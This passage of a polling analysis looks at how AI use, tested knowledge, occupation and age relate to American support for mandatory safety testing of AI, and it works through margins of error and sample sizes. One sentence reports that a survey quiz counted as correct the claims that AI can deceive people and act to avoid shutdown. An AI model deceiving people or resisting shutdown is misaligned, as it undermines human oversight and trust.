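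Users were much more likely than adults overall to support letting third parties find and report vulnerabilities (83% compared with 66%), a gap far outside the margin of error. People who had used chatbots in 2023 had probably seen them make mistakes, and may have better understood why outsiders should look for such mistakes.

People who had used AI were also more likely to trust technology companies to keep their commitments: 67% did, compared with 48% of all adults. Since 80% of users wanted a law making the commitments compulsory, at least 47% of users trusted the companies and still wanted a law.

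The 2025 Gallup survey supports that conclusion, although Vigers and Lall don't break down the results on testing by age or AI use. In the survey, 31% of all adults and 46% of AI users trusted AI to make fair decisions. Trust was less common among people who wanted to maintain safety rules (30%) than among those who preferred speed (56%). But so many more people wanted the rules that, by these figures, about 77% of those who trusted AI wanted them, as did about 81% of everyone else.

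Other characteristics of early users may explain their answers. They were more educated: 20% of people with bachelor's degrees had used AI in the past month, compared with 12% of those with a high school education. If college graduates supported testing more than others by the same margin in 2023 as in AIPI's 2026 poll, education would account for only about two points of the gap between users and nonusers. Users also followed the subject more closely, and 63% knew about the White House commitments, compared with 26% of nonusers.

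Another possible explanation is that an unusual number of the users agreed with whatever Ipsos asked. Their results were higher than the national figures on all seven questions about support, trust or agreement for which Ipsos published both. Real enthusiasm would also produce that pattern.

### Knowledge, tested and self-rated

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette published by the Future of Life Institute, is unusual in testing what people know about AI. The firm surveyed 2,000 adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025, and asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do various things. It scored the answers on 16 items about what AI can already do. High scorers (24% of the sample) got at least 12 right, and low scorers (15%) got no more than seven right.

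Seventy-one percent of high scorers on the quiz thought AI with the skills of a human expert should either never be developed or be developed only once people had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, compared with 45% of low scorers. This 26-point gap has a margin of error of about ±7 points before allowing for weighting, so high scorers were clearly more cautious.

Part of the relationship may come from the quiz. Its correct answers included the claims that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People worried about AI are more likely to believe these claims, so the quiz partly measures worry. Age is also a factor, since 47% of high scorers were 55 or older, while 36% of low scorers were under 35.

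People who described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert were less cautious, with 46% supporting unrestricted development of advanced AI. Support was 39% among both daily AI users and people who scored low on the knowledge quiz. Self-rated knowledge and frequent use are therefore poor substitutes for tested knowledge. Among high scorers, 45% claimed only a basic understanding.

The survey had no question about a testing mandate. The closest policy it covered was regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, which was the most popular approach among high scorers and self-described experts and the second most popular among daily users. It was not among the three most popular approaches for people who had never used AI, but an immediate pause until AI is proven safe was. People favored strict rules whether or not they were familiar with AI, but those unfamiliar with it seemed more willing to stop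 development altogether.

### Technology workers

In the AI Policy Institute's July 2024 California poll, 64% of technology workers supported Senate Bill 1047 and 17% opposed it, compared with 59% and 20% of all voters. The institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* mentions technology workers in its headline, presumably because the bill's best-known opponents were technology companies.

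The 64% figure for technology workers is too uncertain to show that they were more supportive than other voters. AIPI didn't report how many technology workers it interviewed, but the published totals make sense only if they were roughly a tenth of the weighted sample. With about 100 technology workers and the design effect implied by the poll's stated margin of error, the margin of error for the 64% is about ±16 points.

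Technology workers were less supportive of the testing requirement than of the bill. They favored the requirement by 60% to 23%, compared with 68% to 9% among other voters. The 14-point difference in opposition is about equal to its margin of error. AIPI's release gives technology workers' support for testing as 70% because it uses the shutdown figure here too, and it reports the 60% as support for liability.

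These workers were more likely than other voters to support the proposed Frontier Model Division, which would add new government oversight (71% compared with 51%). Their doubts about testing, if real, probably didn't come from a general objection to regulation. Some may have had practical concerns about the tests, such as how a developer could establish whether a model is capable of catastrophic harm.

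In the Bryson Gillette survey, 39% of technology workers and 52% of people working on AI supported unrestricted development. But heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among the AI workers, so at least 52% of them supported that too. At least 4% of the AI workers therefore supported two nearly opposite policies, and the overlap could be much larger. Some may have agreed with each proposal regardless of what it said, or may not have worked on AI at all.

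### Separating age from use

AIPI found less support for testing among younger people than older people, even though younger people generally use AI more and the Ipsos poll found more support among users. Younger people also report understanding AI better (CBS News, 2026), and Quinnipiac University (2025) found large differences between generations in how much people feel they know about it.

Both results could be true. Suppose half of the 2023 users were under 35, compared with 30% of nonusers, and people under 35 were 26 points less supportive of testing than older people. Age alone would then have made users about five points less supportive than nonusers. Users were actually about seven points more supportive, so the difference between users and nonusers of the same age would have been about 12 points.

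Age is an imperfect guide to AI use. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 46% of adults aged 30 to 49 had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, compared with 37% of those under 30 and 21% of those 65 and older. In AIPI's poll, voters aged 35 to 49 supported the testing bill at about the national rate, so heavy use can't be the main reason for the low support among the youngest voters in that poll. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) finds that the age gap in AI use is narrowing.

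*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study covering several countries, comes closest to separating the effects of age and familiarity with AI. It estimates how support for AI regulation varies with age, knowledge of AI, education, income and several attitudes. Support rose with both age and knowledge, even though younger people may be more familiar with AI. But the study measured knowledge instead of use, asked about regulation in general, and included respondents in Brazil, India and South Africa.

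To separate age from use in the United States, a pollster would need to ask the same people about a testing mandate, their age and how often they use AI, and then compare users with nonusers within each age group. Tested knowledge and occupation would need questions of their own. The sample should be random, given the problems with young respondents in opt-in panels, and it would have to be large. For a margin of ±10 points on the gap between two groups, with support around 70% and a design effect of 1.5, each group needs about

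2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 1.96² × 1.5 / 0.1² = 242 people

Only about a fifth of adults 65 and older are heavy AI users, so finding 242 of them would take about 1,150 older respondents, or a national sample of around 5,000. Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey was about that large, so this is feasible. A pollster could also interview extra older users and then give their answers less weight in the overall results.

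Even that survey couldn't show whether using AI changes people's minds, because that would require questioning the same people before and after they started using it. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, but it asked whether the government had done enough to regulate AI, not whether companies should have to test it. In the second survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. The eight-point gap is within its margin of error of about ±9 points.

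Annenberg's result leans in the opposite direction from Ipsos' 2023 finding, and the makeup of AI users has changed greatly since then. The Next Web reported that 49% of adults used AI chatbots by early 2026. Users in July 2023 were early adopters who knew an unusual amount about AI policy, while today's users include many people who use a chatbot for work or homework and pay little attention to the politics of AI.

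Wider use also makes any difference between users and nonusers harder to see in published results. The gap between users and all adults equals the gap between users and nonusers multiplied by the share of nonusers. When 15% of adults were users, a seven-point difference between users and nonusers put users six points above the national figure, but at 49% the same difference would put them only about 3.5 points above it. Early users may still support a testing mandate more than other people do, but the 2023 result is no longer good evidence that AI users in general do.
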